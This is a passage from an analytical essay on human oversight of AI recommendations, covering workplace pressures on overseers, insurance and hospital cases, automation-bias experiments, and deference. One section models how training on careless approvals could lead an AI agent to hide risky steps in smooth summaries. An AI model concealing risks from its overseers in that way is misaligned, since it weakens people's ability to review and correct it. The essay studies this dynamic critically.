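| Refusing is easy | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Wrong overrides bring discipline, and every override needs a signature | 10 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| The same, and following the AI shields her from blame | 3 | 5 | 1 | 75% |

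Suppose 30 proposals look doubtful to Marta this month, and each has an even chance of being bad. In the first two situations she refuses all 30 and stops about 15 bad ones. In the third she reads them just as carefully but approves them all. Marta notices the problem and approves anyway, unlike a clerk who approves from habit and never notices it.

She would still refuse an obvious forgery, because *p* is then close to 1, unless *t* is greater than *B*. In that case the threshold is above 100 per cent, and she does better by approving even what she knows to be wrong.

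Time quotas and agreement targets raise *t*, because they penalise correct refusals along with mistaken ones. Discipline for wrong overrides raises *D*. *B* depends on how severely the council punishes a bad approval and how likely it is to discover one. A supervisor sees a refusal the same day, but a bad approval may go unnoticed for months or forever.

The model leaves out Marta's conscience, which would add to *B*. Her threshold also depends on what she believes, so a false rumour that the council dismissed someone for an override can raise it as much as a real rule.

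### A nurse and a sepsis alert

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, described a rule of this kind to the Wall Street Journal in 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells her account. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for the test, which came back negative. Drawing blood could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

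UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends the protocol but does not require it. It said that a nurse who thinks an alert makes no sense should use clinical judgement and contact the physician, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. In both accounts the nurse contacts a physician, but the accounts conflict over whether she needs permission and what she risks. Scientific American reported on Beebe again in early 2026, when she had worked at UC Davis Health for 17 years. That report was about a different system, a chest sensor whose alerts nurses often found hard to interpret.

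If the hospital is right about its rules, Beebe had an alternative without knowing it, like Hilda facing the robber's empty gun. In the model, someone who is sure that an alert is wrong might follow it for another reason. A nurse who is certain worries little about discipline for a wrong override, because she does not expect to be wrong. She compares *t*, the effort of getting a physician's approval, with *B*, and she has little to fear from an unnecessary blood test if she follows the protocol.

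A hospital may still be right to make ignoring a sepsis alert harder than acting on it, because untreated sepsis can kill quickly and an unnecessary blood test usually does little harm. A physician's second opinion also protects the patient from an overconfident nurse. These reasons are weaker for patients like Beebe's, whose illness may cause the algorithm to err and who may be more vulnerable to infection.

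Nurses who challenge an AI alert have a harder case to make when the doctor whose approval they need trusts the system. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's research on a hospital's sepsis alert system. Nurses had to discuss its alerts with doctors, and one recalled that they would gather more information "to arm ourselves for that phone call". Elish also found a doctor who advised colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians.

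### What nurses say in surveys

National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Of these, 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Within that group of about 250, 17 per cent said they could override the algorithm, 31 per cent said they could not, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

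Advisory Board, a health-care research company, describes a second survey by the union, to which over 2,300 nurses responded between January and March 2024. Half of them said their employers used algorithms to measure patients' acuity (how ill they are and how much nursing they need). Of those, 69 per cent said their own assessments differed from the computer's. Where automated systems predicted patients' outcomes, risks and discharge needs, 40 per cent of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Those nurses face what this report earlier called compulsion, because they have no way to refuse.

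The union campaigns for a pause on AI in health care, and nurses with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. A difference between a nurse's assessment and a computer's also doesn't show which was right. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports a 2026 survey from outside the union, by the website Nurse.org, but gives no sample size. In that survey, 40 per cent said nurses had no meaningful input into the choice and use of AI tools, and another 41 per cent were unsure.

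All three surveys measure what nurses believe about their workplaces. They show that many nurses feel unable to refuse the AI, which matters because people act on their beliefs, but they don't show how often hospitals punish nurses for overriding it.

### Days of care and seconds of review

In health insurance, the AI often proposes denying care, and a clinician approves the denial. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* recounts a report by STAT, a health news site, that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's projection. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, adds in *No, the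 UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide".

One per cent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee could not allow one extra day without missing it. If it applied to an average, the employee could offset a longer stay with a shorter one, but could not act on a belief that the algorithm was generally too strict.

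Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the company used nH Predict as they allege. A federal judge ruled that federal law displaced several of their claims, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that physicians and clinical staff would decide claims. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (August 2026) also argues that customers would not have paid the same premiums if they had known that the tool would replace the promised review.

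The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. These records could show whether anyone lost pay or a job for departing from the algorithm's estimate. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

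The nH Predict complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. News reports often call this a 90 per cent error rate, but patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate does not show how many of all the denials were wrong. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If that is true, a clinician who approved a wrong denial would almost never hear about it. A personal loss of 10 that arises only 0.2 per cent of the time would average 0.02, which is less than even the *t* of 0.1 in the first row of the table, so a clinician who thought only of personal consequences would never refuse.

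The other lawsuit is about how quickly doctors signed off on denials. The insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx to find claims whose diagnosis codes do not meet its coverage policies, and sends them to company doctors for sign-off. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents that the doctors had used it to deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. A former company doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

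Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side set out its case, the company says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says PxDx speeds up payment for covered services. The plaintiffs call the doctors' role "superficial rubber-stamping".

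The court dismissed half of the original plaintiffs and the main claim for benefits. It allowed some of the remaining plaintiffs to claim that Cigna had breached its duties as the manager of their health plans or had broken California's unfair competition law. In the *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, the two sides asked for more time to prepare. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of three million members. The court has not decided how long the doctors spent on each claim or whether their review was adequate.

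### Override rates in public agencies

From 2014, Polish labour offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change a person's profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases (Niklas 2019, *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*). Critics suggested that clerks rarely did so because they lacked time, feared their supervisors or believed the algorithm was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

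The 0.58 per cent, like the 97 per cent approval rate for permission prompts, is not enough to distinguish pressure from agreement, since the algorithm may have placed nearly everyone correctly. We also need to know what a refusal involved or how the clerks responded when the system was wrong.

Some agencies make refusing more work than agreeing. In 2024, the campaign group Privacy International published documents about a tool that the British Home Office uses to select immigration cases for action. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The requirement may improve the reasons for refusals, but it raises *t* for every refusal, including correct ones.

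Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests that workers can still use their own judgement when they need a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm. Child-welfare workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of an algorithm that scores the risk to the child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Workers followed its recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had other information about the families. The approval requirement would be only a small obstacle, though, if supervisors readily agreed.

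### Doubling the output of 802 developers

An output target can put pressure on reviewers even if it isn't a target for approvals. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the product per engineer per month. A reviewer who sends a change back delays a colleague's progress towards that target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

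The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The whole company produced 3.1 times as many, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received written comments from a human fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while the share approved silently stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

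As human review thinned, the share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if that review had been catching many serious mistakes. In the two weeks after merging AI-written changes, developers also did not open bug fixes more often than new features. Automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent, may have caught what people would have caught. Much of the lost human review may also have been unnecessary. Either way, these results are evidence against the view that less scrutiny quickly leads to worse code.

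The evidence has limits, some of which He and colleagues point out. Reversals do not capture every defect, outage or piece of code that later becomes hard to maintain. A flat reversal rate also still means more reversals when the number of pull requests grows. Each developer's reversals rose 1.4 times, while pull requests rose 1.8 times. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change and found nothing wrong.

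The target may not have caused the decline in review either. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. Review has also declined at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed a smaller share of those written with AI than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, comments per line had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes, and to 46 per cent on other changes. Some of these organisations may also have had productivity targets, but a growing volume of code could produce the decline without them.

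Nothing in the study suggests that the company punished anyone for rejecting AI-written code. He and colleagues note that another employer, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Those engineers refused the tools themselves, and colleagues who keep their jobs by using the tools may still be free to reject AI-written code.

### Who takes the blame

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which investigators first blamed largely on the operators. A relief valve had stuck open,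 but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

Marta could end up in the same position. If she has eight seconds per claim and a forged one gets through, the log records that she approved it. The council can then hold her responsible for the loss, even though requiring her approval did little to prevent it. It can discipline her and retrain the other clerks without changing the quota.

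The threat of such blame improves an overseer's judgement only if she has the time and information to exercise it. The blame raises *B* and so lowers the threshold for refusing, which might lead overseers to refuse more often. But a clerk who has no time to form a view of *p* cannot tell which claims to refuse. She can refuse at random and miss her target, or approve the claims and hope they are sound.

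The third row of the table is based on the opposite assumption, that following the AI protects the overseer. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this for doctors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They recruited 2,000 American adults as mock jurors, and each read one of four versions of a case in which an AI system advised a doctor and the patient came to harm. The versions varied in whether the AI recommended standard or non-standard treatment and whether the doctor accepted its advice. Participants judged doctors who accepted standard advice more leniently than those who rejected it, but they did not show similar leniency to doctors who rejected non-standard advice and provided standard care.

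In the first comparison, a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The second comparison suggests that the AI's advice matters too. Standard care is usually a doctor's safest defence, but it protected the doctor less when the AI had recommended something else.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In different versions of the case, the radiologist had used no AI, an AI that also missed the problem, or an AI that found it.

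| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| Also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| Found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting a correct AI finding made the radiologist look considerably worse. Agreeing with a mistaken all-clear gave little protection, since the differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence supports a higher *D* more clearly than a lower *B*. The fall from 10 to 3 in the third row of the model is much larger than any difference in this experiment.

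Fear of liability should also lead radiologists to go along with the AI's warnings, even doubtful ones, but it gives them little reason to accept an all-clear. If the system reports a bleed, overriding it risks a lawsuit, while accepting a false alarm usually means only an extra test. If it reports nothing, the radiologist can order that test anyway at little legal risk.

Participants in both experiments read short written cases, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. The experiments also studied jurors rather than clinicians. A clinician who has never heard of these results may fear the employer's disciplinary procedure more than a lawsuit.

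### Is this just what having a job means?

Employers set the pace of work, measure results and require signatures, and people know this when they take a job. A cashier who needs a colleague's approval for a large transfer is not being coerced. Under Wertheimer's theory, a manager who threatens to dismiss a clerk unless she does her duty is not coercing her either. On this view, an overseer who dislikes the targets can complain or resign, and the approvals she gives in the meantime are as free as anything else people do for wages.

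This is largely right about coercion. Requiring a slow form or a supervisor's signature is not a threat, and disciplining people for careless overrides can be legitimate. Sterz and colleagues' example of the admissions officer who overrides a system out of racism shows why an employer should not exempt every refusal from consequences.

It is less convincing about what the employee agreed to. Beebe had worked at UC Davis for well over a decade before the hospital introduced the chest sensor in 2023, and the engineers in He and colleagues' study learned of their target by email. If quitting would mean losing their home, an employee who stays after such a change has accepted it only in a weak sense. An agreement target can also contradict the job. If the council employs Marta to judge claims and then penalises her for disagreeing with the system, she cannot fully meet both demands.

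Even a fully informed and willing employee cannot consent on behalf of the people a decision affects. If a clerk gladly accepts a bonus for agreeing with the system, the family waiting for its rent money still has not agreed to that arrangement.

The model helps to separate pressures that distort an overseer's judgement from those that do not. Suppose that approving a bad claim does ten times as much harm to the public as refusing a good one. If the council's penalties have the same ratio, and refusing has no other downside for Marta, she should refuse whenever *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Doubling both penalties leaves this threshold unchanged, because 2/22 is the same fraction. Severe penalties therefore need not distort her reasons to refuse, but even mild ones can if they punish only one kind of mistake. No employer can make an agreement target proportionate in this way, because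 refusing a forgery counts against Marta as much as refusing a sound claim.

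## How the AI's answer displaces the overseer's own judgement

An overseer can have enough time, a working reject button and no reason to fear using it, and still decide very little. Suppose Marta's council drops her quota and promises never to punish an honest override. Her screen still shows "Recommend: pay" above the papers, so she opens them looking for signs that the recommendation is wrong, when her job is to work out whether the council owes this person money. If the file is incomplete, she may find none and approve a payment she would have questioned had she read the papers first.

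This is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Part of the explanation is anchoring, in which a first estimate influences a person's later judgement even when they have reason to depart from it.

### An answer that comes first

According to the review, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured the bias most clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

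| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment used no real product, so it shows how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice but doesn't measure how often a working system would mislead them.

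*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when the AI's explanation came first.

### Explanations, confidence and missing options

An explanation gives an overseer something to check, but it can also make an answer look as if someone has already checked it. Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky listened to people think aloud while answering questions with a language model's help. Supporting details, inconsistencies within them and cited sources all affected how much people relied on an answer. Many people suspect that fluent, assured prose increases automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but the studies it reviews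 did not test it directly.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis according to which explanations reduce over-reliance if checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to make that effort. Marta could check "bank account unchanged since 2019" in a few seconds. She would gain much less from a page of reasoning she could verify only by reading the whole file.

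Seeing an AI's answer can also make people less willing to admit that they do not know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by researchers at three French and Italian universities. With AI advice, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44 to 3 per cent. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent while accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent, and paying people for accuracy barely helped. Accuracy that low suggests the advice was mostly wrong, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use of a good system. But "I don't know" is often the right response for an overseer, who can then refer the case to a colleague.

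An AI's ranking can settle a matter before the overseer has considered it. If a system sorts 200 claims by risk and Marta has time for only the top 60, the ranking determines which 140 nobody will examine. Similarly, a physician who receives a list of three likely diseases may compare them carefully, but if the patient has a fourth disease, the physician will miss it unless she considers diseases that aren't on the list.

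### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

If anchoring were the whole problem, overseers could avoid it by answering before they see the AI's recommendation. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students among them, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

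The experimenters told all participants that the AI had reached 96 per cent accuracy when its developers validated it. But they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell in steps, from 90 per cent in the first ten cases to 60 per cent in the next ten, 50 per cent in the third ten and zero in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

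Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants accepted 42 per cent of those recommendations. From the second block onwards, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did unaided.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed the decline. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

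Answering before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first were 52 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. This doesn't establish that answering first does harm, because there were 24 people in each group, their scores varied widely, and the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors.

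The judge-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but participants became less confident in them, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. The mismatched traces alone are unlikely to explain the poor final scores, because participants gave their initial answers from the same material.

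Unlike physicians in a clinic, participants had no patient to examine and little other information. The AI also deteriorated within a single sitting, whereas real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go. All participants completed the four blocks in the same order, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect of order. The findings also seem to conflict with the Columbia research, in which seeing the recommendation first increased deference. This may be because the heart-sound AI gave only a label, with no explanation to shape how a physician listened. Still, an answer from an AI with a strong reputation can lead someone to reverse a judgement they have already made.

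### Physicians with language models

Physicians can also choose to consult a language model, which gives a diagnosis with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

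Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were 28 points lower on average. The training did not fully protect physicians from flawed advice. But no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the absence of good advice.

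Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had a better result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which tested 70 American clinicians with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they consulted the AI after answering and 85 per cent when they saw its analysis first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Consulting the AI after answering raised the score for these decisions in 36 per cent of cases and lowered it in 8 per cent.

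Everett and colleagues also found signs that clinicians can anchor the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician had gone first, but only 3 per cent of the time otherwise. If a clinician takes such agreement as confirmation, she may be relying on a repetition of her own opinion.

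### Direct answers and unused skills

An overseer needs enough skill to recognise a bad answer, and the way the AI helps may weaken that skill. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, that reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. He gives no figures for the size of either effect.

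*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides similar evidence. In its experiments, 61 per cent of the people with access to an AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent, doing worse than people who had used it in other ways. Their solve rate was also 11 points lower than on a test they had taken before using the AI. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been more likely to give up, though the comparison with their earlier scores partly accounts for this.

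People do not always notice when AI help weakens their own judgement, and those who do may keep relying on it. MIT News describes a study of AI help in judging the news, in which roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined. The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which chess students who could call on an AI whenever they liked learned less than half as much as students for whom the system regulated its help. The students with unrestricted access knew that they relied on the AI too much, yet used it more and more.

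Most of this evidence comes from people learning a task or doing it for an experiment. It shows that help can keep people from developing a skill, but a clerk with ten years' experience may lose hers much more slowly.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these concerns into an argument that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, actions and results faster than its user can review them. The user therefore moves from doing the work to watching it, and has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider other explanations. These skills weaken, and the user loses track of what the agent is doing. To cope, the user adopts shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. When something rare and difficult goes wrong, the user is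 poorly prepared to step in. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem in industrial control an irony of automation.

Poorly reviewed approvals could also make the AI's later plans worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they may count a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, training then makes smooth, confident and oversimplified plans more common, and such plans give the next overseer less to question. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is the measure of success but no longer depends on careful review.

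Some invented figures show how the loop could tip. Suppose an agent can describe a risky step frankly or hide it in a smooth summary. Careful overseers approve 80 per cent of the frank plans and 60 per cent of the smooth ones. Tired overseers approve 70 per cent of the frank plans, because the stated risks make them hesitate, and 95 per cent of the smooth ones. If *c* is the share of reviews that are careful, smooth plans win more approvals when

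0.60*c* + 0.95(1 − *c*) > 0.80*c* + 0.70(1 − *c*),

which means when *c* is below 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Above that level, training on approvals rewards frankness. Below it, training rewards concealment, which makes careful review harder still.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiments. It cites good evidence that people over-rely on automated advice and some evidence that AI assistance weakens skills. Its claim that the same decline occurs in people who oversee agents for months is an inference. Many of the studies it cites examined people who used AI to do their own tasks, such as writing essays. Someone who checks an agent's work closely is still practising judgement, so the title describes passive approval better than oversight in general.

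The loop is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". It would occur only if developers trained on approvals without checking their quality and nothing else in training corrected the result. Mitchell and colleagues do not document an agent whose plans became harder to scrutinise because its developer trained it on careless approvals, though research on flattery makes the mechanism credible by showing that users can prefer answers that serve them badly. They also note a shift towards feedback from other AI systems, which would weaken the loop but leave people with less chance to correct the system.

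They reply to critics who expect users to adapt to agents, as users did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder than evaluating search results, but people may still get better at it.

### Unfree, or only mistaken?

Nobody threatened the physicians in these trials, but Fischer and Ravizza's test also requires that a person would at least sometimes follow a good reason to decide otherwise.

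Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment in which 359 people followed an AI's advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was correct and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The two rates would have been about the same if people had ignored the quality of the advice, so the 13-point gap shows some response to reasons, though a weak one. The physicians who heard the heart sounds did better, rejecting 58 per cent of the recommendations in the last block. Both groups pass a test that requires a response to reasons only "at least sometimes", though the averages could include individuals who would have accepted any advice.

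An overseer can also respond to reasons to trust or distrust the adviser. A physician who cannot hear a faint murmur may sensibly rely on the AI, as long as she would stop if it began to fail. She still governs her decision, even though the AI supplies the diagnosis.

The judge-first group had evidence of such a failure, because each participant could see how often the AI contradicted them. A physician who is right 80 per cent of the time on her own, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree in about two cases out of ten with an AI that is 96 per cent accurate, and in eight with one that is always wrong. The accurate AI would produce eight or more disagreements in fewer than one in 5,000 blocks of ten cases. Yet only eight of the 24 people in that group reported the decline, even when the experimenters asked about it. Nobody had told them to keep count, and they could attribute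 any single disagreement to their own mistake.

Automation bias of this kind makes an approval mistaken and poorly informed, but does not by itself make it unfree. The physicians were still weighing the sounds against the recommendation, but they gave the recommendation too much weight because someone had given them an outdated figure. If a hospital repeats a supplier's outdated figure, it bears much of the responsibility for the resulting errors.

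The bias is stronger when no sign of failure would change a person's answer, as with Marta once she had stopped reading. The chess students, by contrast, recognised a good reason to ask for less help but did not act on it, which looks more like a lack of self-control than a mistake.

### When deferring is the better choice

Following better advice than one's own is often the right thing to do, and a patient does not become less free by trusting a good doctor. The case for deference can be put exactly. Suppose there are two possible answers, the overseer is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

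*r*(1 − *h*) : *h*(1 − *r*).

If *h* is 0.80 and *r* is 0.96, the odds are 6 to 1 in the AI's favour. A physician who believed the 96 per cent figure and had no special reason to trust her ear in this case therefore reasoned well when she deferred to the AI. If the AI's true accuracy was 50 per cent, the odds were 4 to 1 in her favour.

People can also trust an AI too little. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants scored 81 per cent with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI working alone scored at least as well as the clinicians it assisted. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Using the model did not improve the radiologists' performance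 on average, because they gave its output too little weight, an error the researchers call automation neglect.

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve accuracy overall. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's answers about radiographs before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects were the same however often the AI was right, the feedback would help on balance as long as the AI was right more than about 26 per cent of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold would be about 42 per cent.

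This defence of taking advice largely succeeds for a person who is deciding about her own affairs and knows how reliable her adviser is. It is weaker for an approval step, because a clerk who accepts every proposal stops none of the errors. If the council keeps Marta as a safeguard, it needs her to defer selectively. In the radiologists' study, AI help did the most good when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain, which suggests when deferring works.

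As AI systems improve, it may become harder to ensure that overseers accept their correct answers and reject their wrong ones. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that organisations will find it harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee an AI that rarely fails.

Loss of skill also affects whether the overseer should defer to the AI. When errors on both sides are equally serious, the formula implies following the AI whenever *r* is greater than *h*. Suppose an AI deteriorates until it is right only 70 per cent of the time. A physician who is right 80 per cent of the time should overrule it when they disagree, but if years of deferring have reduced her accuracy to 60 per cent, she should follow it.

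## Need, trust and lack of alternatives in taking AI advice

Marta judges claims for the council, and physicians make judgments for their patients. Someone who asks an AI system about her illness, debts, legal dispute or marriage is deciding about her own life. No employer counts how often she disagrees with the system, but she may still have had little choice about where to get advice.

### How many people ask, and why

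The best figures are on health. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32 per cent had asked AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who had, 65 per cent named quick information as a major reason, 19 per cent named the cost of seeing a doctor or other provider, and 18 per cent said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Each of the last two groups is about 6 per cent of all adults.

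Need is more common among the young and the poor. Among users under 30, 38 per cent gave the lack of a provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 6 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Among users with incomes below $40,000, 32 per cent gave cost. These subgroups are small, since only 458 people in the sample had used AI for health. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a similar pattern in a larger survey from late 2025. Fourteen per cent of recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit. The share was 32 per cent in households earning less than $24,000 and 2 per cent in those earning $180,000 or more.

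But richer people are more likely than poorer people to use chatbots for health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 48 per cent of upper-income adults do so, compared with 28 per cent of lower-income adults. It also found that 22 per cent of all adults use them partly because they cost little or nothing. That is more than three times the share in KFF's survey who named being unable to afford a provider as a major reason. The low cost evidently also attracts many people who could pay for a doctor.

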